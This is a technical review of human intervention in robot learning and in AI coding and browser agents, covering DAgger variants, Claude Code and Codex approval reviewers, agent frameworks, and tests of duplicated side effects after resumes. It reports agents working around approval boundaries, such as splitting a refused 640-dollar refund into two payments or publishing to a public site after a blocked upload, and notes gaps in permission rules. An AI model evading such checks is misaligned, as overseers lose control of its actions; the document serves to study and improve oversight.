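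Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. They trained a first version on 10,000 recorded human actions and then gave each method five rounds of up to 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than behavioural cloning or DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds. In tests with a real car on a track with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger car never collided or left the road. The DAgger car collided once and left the road once, and the behavioural-cloning car collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger and behavioural-cloning cars drove only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues note that so little data has limited statistical significance.

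The system also learned from the moment of each takeover. The learner consisted of several neural networks, and the system measured doubt by how much they disagreed. It recorded the doubt at each takeover and used the average over the last quarter of takeovers as a threshold. When Kelly and colleagues started simulated drives in situations above the threshold, the car collided 12 times as often per metre and left the road 20 times as often as when they started below it. A person's takeovers can thus show where a system is unreliable, as well as what it should do there.

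These results support the claim that interventions make good training data, at least per recorded action. Similarly, in the simulations in *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a learner that asked for help only when it expected to deviate from its supervisor performed as well as DAgger with 88% fewer supervisor actions. But that supervisor was a program, which never gets tired or distracted. Counting recorded actions also leaves out the effort of watching. Under HG-DAgger, someone has to monitor the car continuously, and Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where people can't spot danger and react quickly.

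### The gap at the handback

HG-DAgger's recording rule excludes the moments before the takeover, when the learner got into trouble, and the moments after the handback. The person returns control when the situation seems safe, but the learner may still be unable to handle a situation that is safe for a human driver. The 10,000 initial recordings make up for some of this, since they show ordinary driving. Still, as Hoque and colleagues point out, a person who decides when to hand back has to guess how the robot will behave next.

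The LazyDAgger algorithm, rather than the person, decides when control changes hands. The robot asks for help when a classifier predicts that its action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount. An earlier algorithm, SafeDAgger, uses the same prediction to decide when the robot takes control back, so if the classifier underestimates the difference, the supervisor gets only a step or two. In LazyDAgger, the robot works out at each step what it would have done while the supervisor acts. It regains control only when the difference between the two actions falls below a threshold lower than the one for asking. This gap between the thresholds, called hysteresis, helps prevent rapid switching between robot and supervisor, as it does between on and off in a thermostat.

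Hoque and colleagues tested both rules on a robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. They trained one policy on 20 demonstrations and then stopped learning, so the rules could differ only in when they returned control to the robot. They ran ten trials of each arrangement.

| | Robot alone | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
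| Switches of control, all trials | None | 53 | 21 |
| Supervisor's actions, all trials | None | 34 | 43 |
| Robot's actions, all trials | 119 | 108 | 47 |

LazyDAgger used nine more human actions than SafeDAgger and succeeded in six more trials. Five of SafeDAgger's failures occurred because the trial reached its limit of 15 actions. In those trials, the supervisor's help ended before the cloth was past the difficult stage, and the robot continued to make slow progress. SafeDAgger's other three failures, and both of LazyDAgger's, occurred because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have. Ten trials per rule are few, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck.

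Longer interventions also reduce the supervisor's burden if switching is slow. Hoque and colleagues measure this burden as the number of switches times the delay per switch, plus the number of actions she takes. Ten interventions of two actions each require 20 delays and 20 actions, whereas two interventions of ten actions each require 4 delays and 20 actions. In the cloth experiment, LazyDAgger's rule burdens the supervisor less when a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as long as an action.

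A robot may reach for an object almost exactly as its supervisor would and still drop it, because the last centimetre allows very little error. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds an estimate of risk, defined as one minus the predicted chance of completing the task. The robot asks for help if the situation is unfamiliar or the risk is high. It regains control only if its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and the risk is low.

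The supervisor chooses how often she is willing to step in, and the algorithm uses past data to set the thresholds for handing her control. If she chooses 1% of steps, the robot hands her control when a situation is riskier or more unfamiliar than 99% of those it has visited. It gets control back only when the risk is below the median. In a study with ten participants who supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task, the robots did 80% better than under the next best algorithm, and the people did 58% better on their own task.

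The gap follows from the way HG-DAgger records its data, and the cloth experiment shows that a premature handback can ruin a task. How much the missing records harm the learned policy remains unmeasured, because the cloth robot wasn't learning. LazyDAgger's simulations, in which the robot did learn, offer some indirect evidence. When Hoque and colleagues went back to letting the classifier decide on the handback, performance fell on two of three tasks and stayed about the same on the third. It fell on all three when they removed the small random disturbances that LazyDAgger adds to the supervisor's actions to widen the range of situations the robot learns from.

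The handback test would also apply to an agent that works with text. While the supervisor handles a refund case by hand, the harness could have the agent propose each next step without carrying it out, and return the case only once the agent's proposals match her actions. In the earlier example, an agent that still proposes to write to the customer about 640 dollars would not get the case back. Since one match can be a coincidence, the shop could add a separate check on how risky the remaining steps are.

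### The takeover as a penalty

A robot that learns by copying a person's actions does only as well as that person. *RLIF* (2023) relies less on the person's skill. It uses reinforcement learning and derives the reward from the person's decision to intervene, so the robot learns to avoid whatever led to a takeover. The person needn't be an expert at the task, as long as they can tell when it is going badly, and nobody has to write a reward function. The method does need a learning algorithm that can train on the robot's data and the person's together, though an existing one worked without modification. The paper lists the safety of letting a partly trained robot act under supervision as an open problem.

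This is the lesson that Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent not to learn. In the example with the gate, a penalty for each takeover would make the agent take the detour, whatever the reward for each route. Taking the detour is the right lesson if the overseer turns the agent back because the bridge beyond the gate is weak, and the Q-learning agent would never learn it. But if the reason is rain, the penalized agent gives up useful work for no benefit.

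Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is right and the interruption carries no information about the task, whereas RLIF assumes that the interruption is the best information available. Penalizing takeovers is reasonably safe when the system can avoid them only by performing well, as with a robot arm under a watching supervisor. It becomes dangerous when the system can also avoid them by hiding its mistakes or not asking for help, because the penalty encourages both.

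A company that wants to learn from interventions also needs a human action to copy. HG-DAgger records a steering angle for every moment of a takeover. Remote staff at Aurora (2026) cannot steer its driverless trucks. They give the truck advice, and its software decides whether and how to follow it. Aurora told a US senator that it records each of these sessions and reviews the recordings to improve its product and internal policies, but it didn't specify whether it trains the driving software on them. The recordings show what a person suggested and what the truck then did, but not how the person would have driven.

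## Design documents: how current AI agents pause, take an answer and continue

The makers of coding agents publish documentation that describes much of what the harness writes into the model's input at a handback, and the rules around it. The documentation shows how the designers want a handback to work, but it is weaker evidence of how the products behave, so their published bug fixes are a useful second source.

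### Claude Code: what the harness checks first

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up a project, and the agent proposes a force push, a command that overwrites the shared copy's history. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, the harness goes through a fixed order, and the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The harness looks for a permission rule that matches the action. The user or the company writes these rules in advance to allow a command, forbid it or demand a prompt.
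2. If no rule matches, reading files and editing them in the project folder go ahead. Protected files, such as the agent's own settings, are an exception.
3. The automated reviewer checks almost everything else.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the model receives a reason.

The rules come first. A rule that forbids a command blocks it in every mode, and a rule that requires a prompt triggers one even in auto mode. But rules match a command's text, not its effect. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses the same push when the agent puts an option between "git" and "push". A user who wants a reliable checkpoint has to add a small program that inspects the whole command.

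In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends any permission rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because the agent could use it to bypass the reviewer. It restores these rules when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules stay in force, so a rule that allows a particular script can still let the agent run it with a destructive option without review.

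In the example, no rule matches, so the force push goes to the reviewer, which blocks force pushes by default. The developer could have authorised it by asking the agent to force-push the branch, but a general request, such as asking for a cleanup, isn't enough.

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's commands. When Claude Code sends the review request itself, it leaves out the results of those commands so that hostile text on a web page can't influence the reviewer directly. The reviewer therefore lacks some facts that the agent has. For example, if the agent learns from a command that a repository is public, the user may have to state this in a message for the reviewer to know it.

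### What the model learns from a denial

A bare rule name, such as "Production Deploy", tells the model what kind of danger the reviewer saw, but not which alternative would pass.

Anthropic describes a case from its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. The agent had tried to get around the failed upload, and it might try to get around a denial too. In auto mode, the main protection against that is the reviewer's check on the next attempt.

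The user can overrule a denial either by marking the action for retry in the list of blocked actions or by approving it in the conversation. When the user marks an action for retry, Claude Code sends the model a message that it may retry that call, and the conversation continues. To approve a force push in the conversation, the user has to name the branch.

If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying" in the conversation, the reviewer blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes the review has happened. Claude Code doesn't store the restriction as a rule, so the reviewer finds it by rereading the conversation at each check. In a long session, the software condenses older messages to save space, and the restriction is lost if this removes the message. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must hold.

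Hard denials are blocks that the user's approval can't lift within auto mode. The reviewer applies its rules in four tiers:

- Hard denials block whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending data such as code or passwords out of the user's environment.
- Soft denials block destructive actions, such as a force push, unless one of the next two tiers applies.
- Exceptions that the user or company has written override soft denials.
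- A specific request from the user overrides the soft denials that remain.

To carry out an action that a hard denial blocks, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A hard denial is less certain to stop a command than a permission rule that forbids it outright, because the reviewer is a model and has to recognise the case. Exceptions from different settings files add up, so a developer's personal exception can override a soft denial that the company wrote.

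Some denials don't reflect any judgement of the action. If the reviewer's answer is missing or unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action rather than run it unreviewed. It can also block an action that another program changed after the review, because the reviewer approved a different call.

### Three blocks in a row, twenty in a session

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

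Approving an action doesn't reset the total number of blocks. Suppose the reviewer has blocked 15 actions and then blocks three in a row, bringing the total to 18. The user approves the next action and auto mode resumes, but after two more blocks the total reaches 20 and the prompts return. The total resets to zero only at that point. The count of consecutive blocks presumably resets as soon as an action goes through. Anthropic describes what happens if the user approves the prompted action, but not what happens if the user refuses it.

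Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on one thing, while twenty spread over a session suggest that the agent and the reviewer disagree about the task in general. Anthropic usually attributes repeated blocks to the reviewer's lack of information about the user's systems. The user can supply this as a plain description of trusted servers and storage, which prevents the same exception from coming up again, whereas a retry settles only one case.

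### When nobody is there to answer

Developers also run Claude Code from scripts, with no one at the keyboard. When such a run reaches a threshold and has no other way to ask for permission, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. It can then finish other parts of the task, but it can also keep proposing actions that the reviewer will refuse.

A stricter setting called dontAsk denies every call that would normally bring up a prompt, as well as the tool the agent uses to ask the user a question. The run never waits, so the agent has to work with the information it has. This setting suits tasks whose permitted actions are known in advance.

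A prompt with a time limit falls between these arrangements and an ordinary prompt. Claude Code shows one when the agent tries to delete a critical location, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to answer, and pressing any key stops the countdown. If the time runs out, the software denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three such prompts time out, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message, which it treats as a sign that someone is there again.

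Silence thus counts as a refusal, which is safer when the action is a deletion. The rule would work poorly for a step that does harm if skipped, such as restarting a service the agent has just stopped.

### Codex: a sandbox and a reviewer at its edge

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files they can change and whether they can reach the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates this technical limit from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for approval. Under the "untrusted" policy, it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it works freely in the sandbox and asks when it needs to leave. Under "never", it doesn't ask, but the sandbox limits still apply unless the user has switched them off.

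The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that can answer these requests in the user's place. The agent receives a condensed record of the conversation, which typically includes the results of tool calls, unlike the record Claude Code sends. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. Actions inside the sandbox are not reviewed.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. The figures are only illustrative, and they don't show whether the user would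 have wanted the four safer routes.

After a denial, Codex sends the main agent a fuller message than Claude Code usually does. Codex includes the reviewer's explanation and instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or other indirect means. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask. These instructions address behaviour like that of the refund agent in the first section, which was refused a payment of 640 dollars and then made two of 320. Trębacz and colleagues write that the designers expect such behaviour because the main agent is optimised to complete the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

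Still, the instruction is text, and the model has to judge what counts as the same outcome. Suppose the reviewer refuses to let the agent send a log file to an outside service. Sending the file to a different outside service is clearly a workaround, but sending a summary could be a workaround or a safer alternative, depending on what the file contains.

Codex reports a timeout differently from a refusal. The action doesn't run in either case, but after a timeout Codex tells the agent that the lack of an answer doesn't prove the action unsafe. A model that couldn't tell the two apart might abandon a harmless plan.

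Codex also stops the agent after repeated denials, but it counts them within one turn, which is the agent's work between two messages from the user. The limit is three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer blocked every sixth action it checked, Claude Code would go back to prompting after 120 checked actions, because it counts denials over the whole session and the total would reach 20. Codex would never stop the agent, because no 50 reviews in a row would contain more than nine denials.

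The consequences differ too. Claude Code shows the user a specific action to approve. Codex ends the whole turn with a warning, and the user must then work out from the record what the agent was attempting.

To overrule a denial, the user picks it from a list of up to ten recent denials. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, not similar actions. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval noted, and the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review, so some of these details may have changed.

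### Pause and resume in agent frameworks

Claude Code and Codex are finished products. A company that builds its own agent, like the shop with its refund agent, often uses a framework, which is a library of ready-made harness parts. With a framework, the run usually stops and waits for an answer instead of continuing after a denial, so the framework has to save the run.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, as released in 2025, the developer marks certain tools as needing approval, either always or depending on the details of the call. When the model calls such a tool, the run stops and returns a list of the pending calls and the state of the run to the developer's program. The program can store the state as text, so the supervisor can answer the next day. She approves or rejects each call, and the program resumes the run from the stored state. The model then receives either the tool's result or a message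 that the call was not approved.

The basic choice is to approve or reject the call. In the refund case, a supervisor who wants to pay 600 dollars instead of 640 would have to reject the call and get the agent to propose the new amount, unless the developer has built a way to edit it. Rejecting takes longer, but it has the advantage that when control returns to the model, the 600 dollars appears in its history as its own proposal.

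LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, leaves more to the developer. An agent built with it runs as a series of steps, and the framework can save a checkpoint between steps. The developer can call "interrupt" inside any step to pause the run, show a person whatever information the developer chose, and wait for an answer. A "resume" command then passes the answer back to the step. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so work done before the pause may be repeated.

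The answer can be a yes, a new amount or a paragraph of explanation, and the developer's code determines what happens to it. In the refund case, the code might change the payment to 600 dollars but leave the model's proposal of 640 in its history, which produces the stale state described in the first section. The framework delivers the answer to the program, but the developer has to make sure the model receives it.

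Both designs can hold a paused run for a long time, but neither automatically checks whether the facts behind the request are still true when the answer arrives. If the customer returned the desk on Saturday and the supervisor approves on Monday, the payment goes out unless the developer has added a check.

### Takeover in browser agents

A browser agent clicks and types on websites for its user, but some steps are reserved for the user, in particular logging in and entering payment details. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, asked the user to take over the browser for these steps. The user typed the password or card number and then returned control.

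OpenAI said it designed Operator not to collect or take screenshots of what the user entered during a takeover. This protects the password, but it also leaves the model with no record of that period. When control returns, the agent has to work out what happened from the current page. If the page shows an account name, it can infer that the login worked.

Other changes may leave no visible sign. Suppose the user takes over to pay for two train tickets and switches to a cheaper departure before paying. The agent resumes on a confirmation page. If the page shows the new departure time, the agent can read it, but would have to notice that it differs from the earlier plan. If the page shows only an order number, the agent may put the old time in the user's calendar. A short note from the user would prevent this and needn't reveal anything about the payment.

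Before the user takes over to log in, the agent can see public pages. Afterwards, it can also act with the user's account until the website ends the session. The login therefore works as a broad approval with no stated end, though the user may think of it as one small step. A separate check then has to limit what the agent does in the account.

In Codex, Auto-review can answer the browser tool's requests to open a new website or domain, but requests to operate an application on the user's computer go straight to the user.

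### How long a yes lasts

A user's approval or refusal can cover one action or all later ones like it. In auto mode, Claude Code offers both choices the first time its file tools try to read something outside the project folder. The user can allow this read and all later ones, allow this one and be asked again, refuse this one and be asked again, or refuse and block such reads from now on. The agent keeps working after any of these answers. The permanent refusal also applies to later sessions until the user removes it.

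Other prompts are broader than they look. One option for a command prompt in Claude Code approves the command and also switches the session to auto mode, so a single answer changes who reviews later actions. Similarly, when the user approves a plan, the agent leaves planning mode, in which it can't normally edit files, and starts work under the permissions the user picks with the approval. The user can edit the plan's text first, so this is one of the few points where a person can correct many future actions at once.

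Companies can reserve some actions for people regardless of the reviewer's decision. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at the health company Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. He is concerned about who speaks for him, so an assurance that a particular message is harmless wouldn't resolve his concern.

Approvals and restrictions also have to survive interruptions of the software itself. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's release notes, lists several repairs from the autumn of 2026:

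- In late October, a fix preserved the user's approval and permission settings when a conversation resumed or split in two.
- In early November, a fix made network approval prompts close when the request behind them had ended.
- A week later, a fix stopped a delayed cancellation from interrupting a later turn.
- On November 18, a fix addressed permission updates that lost existing sandbox restrictions.

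Each fix implies that the product had sometimes done the opposite, and each time a setting, question or answer had become disconnected from the situation it belonged to. The notes don't record how often this happened or whether it caused harm.

The same notes show that the decision to continue interrupted work quickly moved from the user to the app. At the end of October, the Codex app let users choose whether to resume or stay paused when they reopened it after a crash. By November 10, it automatically resumed eligible conversations that had been active in the past 24 hours. A user who had closed the app to stop the agent might prefer the earlier behavior.

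### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | Who decides first | What the model is told | How long an approval lasts | What ends the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | A permission rule, or an action beyond routine reads and edits | Fixed rules, then the automated reviewer | Usually the name of the rule it matched | One action, unless the user makes it standing | A safer route or a retry; after repeated blocks, the user's approval |
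| Codex, Auto-review | A request to leave the sandbox, or a tool call that needs approval | The reviewer agent | The reviewer's explanation and an instruction not to work around it | One retry of the exact action, with a new review | A safer route, the user's answer or the end of the turn |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A call to a tool that the developer marked | A person, through the developer's program | The tool's result, or that the call was not approved | One call, or longer if the developer allows it | A decision on the pending call and a restart from the saved state |
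| LangGraph | An "interrupt" in the developer's code | Whoever the developer's program asks | Whatever the developer's code passes on | As long as the developer's code provides | A "resume" command with the answer |
| Operator, takeover | A login or payment step | The user, at the agent's request | The page as it looks afterwards | For a login, until the website ends the session | The user returns control |

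The table shows how approval reaches the model in each design, but it shows much less about how the reasons behind decisions do. The automated reviewers give a reason, at least as a rule name, but the people who overrule them don't have to. When a user marks a blocked force push for retry, the model learns that it may repeat the call, but not whether the branch was unimportant or the user had made a backup, which matters when it considers force-pushing another branch.

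OpenAI also sets no time limit on the one retry that a Codex user can grant. The approval applies only to the exact action in the same context, but an identical command can have a different effect an hour later if someone has changed the files. The second review might catch this, but only if the reviewer can see the change.

Takeover leaves the largest gap in what the agent knows. Operator's user could act freely in the browser and return control without describing what had changed, and the agent had no record to compare with the page. LazyDAgger returned control to the robot only when the robot's next action would be close to the supervisor's. None of the five agent designs includes a comparable test of whether the model has understood the new situation before it acts.

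## Software tests: does a resumed run repeat or lose work?

LangGraph restarts an interrupted step after a person answers. Repeating an order lookup is harmless, but if the step had also emailed the customer, the customer gets a second email. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo an email or a payment, and the restored state may have no record of either. "Continue" can therefore mean several things once a run has had side effects.

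Crashes make it harder to avoid repeating or losing work. Suppose a harness has to issue an approved refund and record it. If it issues the refund and crashes before writing the record, it finds no record when it restarts and issues the refund again. If it writes the record first and crashes before issuing the refund, it finds the record when it restarts and skips the refund. Engineers call the first policy at-least-once and the second at-most-once. The refund should happen exactly once, but the harness can't guarantee that alone because the refund and the record are in different systems.

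### Six properties of a correct resume

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, breaks "continue" down into six properties that an agent framework should have:

- Prefix continuation: the run picks up from the state it had reached and doesn't start over from its initial values.
- Effect exactly-once: each side effect happens at most once, however often the run pauses, crashes and resumes.
- Fork determinism: if a supervisor deliberately goes back to an earlier pause and gives a different answer, the run follows the new answer.
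- Checkpoint validity: the framework refuses to save state that breaks the format the developer defined, and reports an error.
- Consume-once: each pause accepts one answer, and a stray copy of that answer does nothing.
- Recovery determinism: only the stored records determine what the run skips and what it repeats, so two recoveries from the same records make the same choice.

A framework that refused to resume anything would satisfy all six, so Khan also requires that the run eventually finishes.

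Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. If a "yes" arrives twice at the same pause, the second may be a duplicate message, which the framework should ignore, or a request for a new attempt, which it should carry out. Khan proves that no software can handle both cases correctly unless the message carries a marker that distinguishes them.

Three popular frameworks have incompatible published rules for completed work. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run doesn't repeat it. LlamaIndex Workflows reruns the code before a pause, and its makers tell developers to make that code safe to repeat. LangGraph saves the results of completed tasks and reuses them. If the shop's agent emails the customer and then waits for the supervisor, the customer gets one email under CrewAI's rule, read literally, and two under LlamaIndex's. A developer who moves the agent from one framework to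 the other gets no warning of the change.

### What happened in the tests

Khan tested five frameworks in the versions current in July 2026. The test programs contain no language model, so each test gives the same result every time, except where several processes compete. They call each framework's own functions to save, pause and resume a run, and count how often each step runs. They cause crashes by raising an error or killing the process. Some also write every side effect to a separate database that the framework doesn't control.

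| Framework | Published rule | What Khan measured |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | A restored run doesn't repeat completed work | A completed step ran again after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Code before a pause runs again | It ran again, as documented |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Completed work doesn't run again | It stayed completed after a human pause but ran again after a crash |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Interrupted runs can resume | After a crash inside a step, the run could not resume |
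| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | The developer's program stores the state | A restore repeated nothing |

In the CrewAI test, the resumed run repeated a completed step, but the framework's own state did not show this. The stored total was 11, the correct value, because CrewAI rebuilt it from the starting values when it ran the step again. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice and the run would have looked correct. The pydantic-graph run repeated nothing because it never finished.

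LangGraph also ignored a changed human answer. The test program answered a pause with "yes", then went back to the same checkpoint and answered "no". LangGraph saved the "no" but acted on the "yes". This happened in all five releases that Khan tried and with all three ways of storing checkpoints. In the shop, a supervisor who approved 700 dollars, then went back and changed the amount to 600, could trigger a second payment of 700. Khan traces the fault to a deliberate design choice: LangGraph reuses the recorded answer so that duplicate messages do no harm, but this also makes it ignore a real change to the answer. LlamaIndex Workflows followed the new answer in the equivalent test.

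### One approval, sixteen payments

LangGraph ignores a duplicate answer that arrives after the run has finished. But if several processes deliver the answer at nearly the same time, each one finds the run still waiting for an answer and carries out the approved action.

Khan measured this with 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16 processes that all resumed the same paused approval. Their arrival times varied by up to 25 milliseconds, and the checkpoints were in one of two common databases. Khan ran each of the 40 combinations ten times, so 400 approvals should have produced 400 actions. They produced 2,628 out of a possible 2,640. In 36 combinations every process carried out the action in every run, and in the other four at least 93% of processes did. When 16 processes started together, one approval led to 16 actions in all ten runs on both databases.

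Another process can repeat the approved action for about as long as the action takes, because LangGraph doesn't finish recording that it has used the answer until the step ends. When the action took two seconds, four processes that arrived within a second of each other all carried it out. A supervisor could cause this by clicking "approve" again when the page seems stuck, if the two clicks reach different processes. The fault also occurred in all ten runs with two processes on separate computers.

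These tests create the collision on purpose, and Khan does not say how often it happens in practice. A team that runs its agent in a single process may never see it.

The results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, Khan. Khan repeated many of the tests on a second computer but had not yet made the test code public, which limits outside checking. Some of the faults match bug reports filed by other developers, including LangGraph's ignored answer and CrewAI's repeated step. Khan also repeated a few tests with live models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, LangGraph ignored the changed answer in 80 of 80 runs. It also saved a malformed checkpoint without an error in 40 of 40 runs, although the test program supplied the malformed data. Khan did not use a live model to test repeats after a crash or competing processes, but a model would probably make little difference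 there, since the fault is in the software that runs its calls.

A software update can fix such faults or add new ones. The version of LangGraph that Khan tested already included fixes for two other faults in this area.

### A refund paid twice

Suppose a customer returns a 700-dollar sofa. The refund exceeds the 500-dollar limit, so the run pauses as usual and the supervisor approves it. The harness sends the request, and the payment service pays 700 dollars. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the harness crashes. When it restarts from the checkpoint, it finds an approved refund and no record of payment, so it sends the request again and the customer receives another 700 dollars.

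Neither the supervisor nor the model made a mistake here. The intervention log contains one approval, but the payment service recorded two valid refunds. The agent's history contains only the later refund, so it will tell the customer that 700 dollars is on the way.

An idempotency key prevents this. It is an identifier that the harness sends with the request so that the receiving service carries it out only once. Suppose the harness creates the key R-81 when the supervisor approves and saves it in a checkpoint before it contacts the payment service. The service stores R-81 with the result of the first payment. What happens after the crash depends on what the harness sends:

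| Request after the restart | What the payment service does | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| 700 dollars, no key | Pays again | 1,400 dollars |
| 700 dollars, key R-81 | Returns the result of the first payment | 700 dollars |
| 690 dollars, key R-81 | Rejects it, because the details don't match the key | 700 dollars |
| 700 dollars, new key R-82 | Pays again | 1,400 dollars |

The last row is the likely outcome if the model writes the key. An ordinary program that restarts from the same state usually produces the same request, but a language model writes the request afresh and may choose a new identifier or word the reason for the refund differently. A key that the harness computes from the whole request can also change, since "sofa arrived damaged" and "damaged sofa" would give two different keys.

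*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a restored agent would repeat a transfer at a simulated bank that detects duplicates by their identifier. The agent was Claude Code running on an open model, Qwen3-32B. After the agent made a transfer, the test restored it to an earlier checkpoint. The agent then sent the transfer again under a new identifier, and the bank accepted it. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. The test is small and covers one model, but it separates the effect of the restore from any general tendency of the model to repeat itself. Zheng and colleagues also collected public bug reports and found problems with side effects in all 12 frameworks and tools they surveyed. One report described Claude Code calling tools twice after the user had approved.

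A stored key can also expire. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses a simulated service whose stated rule is to keep keys for 24 hours. Under such a rule, a harness that crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday could send the right key and still pay twice.

RetryBench also tests whether models choose the right key when they see two. The prompt gave the valid key and, in some versions, an extra one that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 decisions, it retried with the wrong key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covers four simulated tasks, but it gives a reason not to let the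 model choose the key.

### Why looking first is not always enough

The agent could also check whether the payment exists before it sends another. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to pay eight coworkers 200 dollars each. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned an error. In one attempt, the agent looked up its payments, found the money already sent and paid the other seven people. In another, it started again from Alex without checking, so he received 400 dollars. The automatic score didn't catch the mistake because it only checked who had received money and that each payment was 200 dollars.

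The paper concludes that checking first is the only policy that works whether or not the payment went through. That holds if the payment has either happened or failed for good by the time the agent checks. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that if the request may still be on its way, an agent that always finishes the task must sometimes do it twice.

In the refund case, suppose the agent sends the request at noon and gets no answer. The request is either lost for good or stuck in a queue that will release it at 12:10. Until then the agent sees the same thing in both cases, a timeout and no refund on the customer's account. The argument then takes three steps:

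1. If the request is lost, an agent that always finishes the task has to send it again. Say it does so by 12:05.
2. If the request is stuck, the agent has seen exactly the same things by 12:05, so it sends the refund again in that case too.
3. At 12:10 the queue releases the original request, and the customer has been paid twice.

Suppose the agent finishes the task within time T when the request is lost, and a payment takes time λ to appear in the records. Any request that stays stuck for longer than T + λ then leads to a duplicate. An agent that waits an hour before retrying is safe against a ten-minute delay but not a two-hour one. An agent that never retries avoids duplicates but leaves the customer without a refund whenever the request is lost.

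The proof assumes that the service accepts no keys, that nobody knows the longest possible delay, and that the agent can rely only on what it observes. With a key, the stuck request and the new one both carry R-81, so whichever arrives first makes the payment and the other does nothing. Li proves that resending a request with the same key until an answer arrives results in exactly one payment, provided the service respects its keys.

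A known limit on the delay also works, because the agent can wait until that time has passed and then check what happened to the original request. Asking a person helps only if that person can find this out.

### Model, harness or tool

Li, who works at Microsoft, then measured how much each part of an agent system contributes to duplicates. The test environment, Limbo, simulates six services, including payments, email and software deployment. It causes faults on purpose and keeps its own record of what each service really did. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models. Its six strongest models produced these duplicates:

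| What went wrong | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the answer got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded but the service reported an error | A server error | 8% |
| The request was still on its way and ran 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

When checking the records could show what had happened, the choice of model mattered most. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of runs with a lost answer, against 0.5% for the stronger ones. Across all faults of this kind, the model accounted for 53% of the variation that Li's analysis could explain, and the tool's rules, such as whether it accepts keys, accounted for 30%. When checking the records couldn't show what had happened, the tool's rules accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. In the double-delivery row, the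 agent has no reason to check because it sees only a success.

In a separate experiment, Li ran the same tasks in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI and a bare-bones harness. The harness accounted for 3% of the explained variation where looking could help and none where it couldn't. This is consistent with Khan's results, because Li's faults all occurred in the services. No harness had to restore itself from a checkpoint after a crash, which is where Khan found differences between frameworks. But when a harness feature automatically retried every failed request up to three times without telling the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

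Li then changed only the tools, so that every action that could cause a duplicate accepted a key. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault. With four models, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for requests still on their way and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

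The exact percentages depend on Li's choices. Requests in the main experiment arrived 90 seconds late, and only two of the eleven action types that could cause duplicates accepted a key at the start. Limbo doesn't measure how often real requests arrive late. When Li removed the instruction that every action should happen exactly once for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% where looking could help, and from 58% to 71% for delayed requests.

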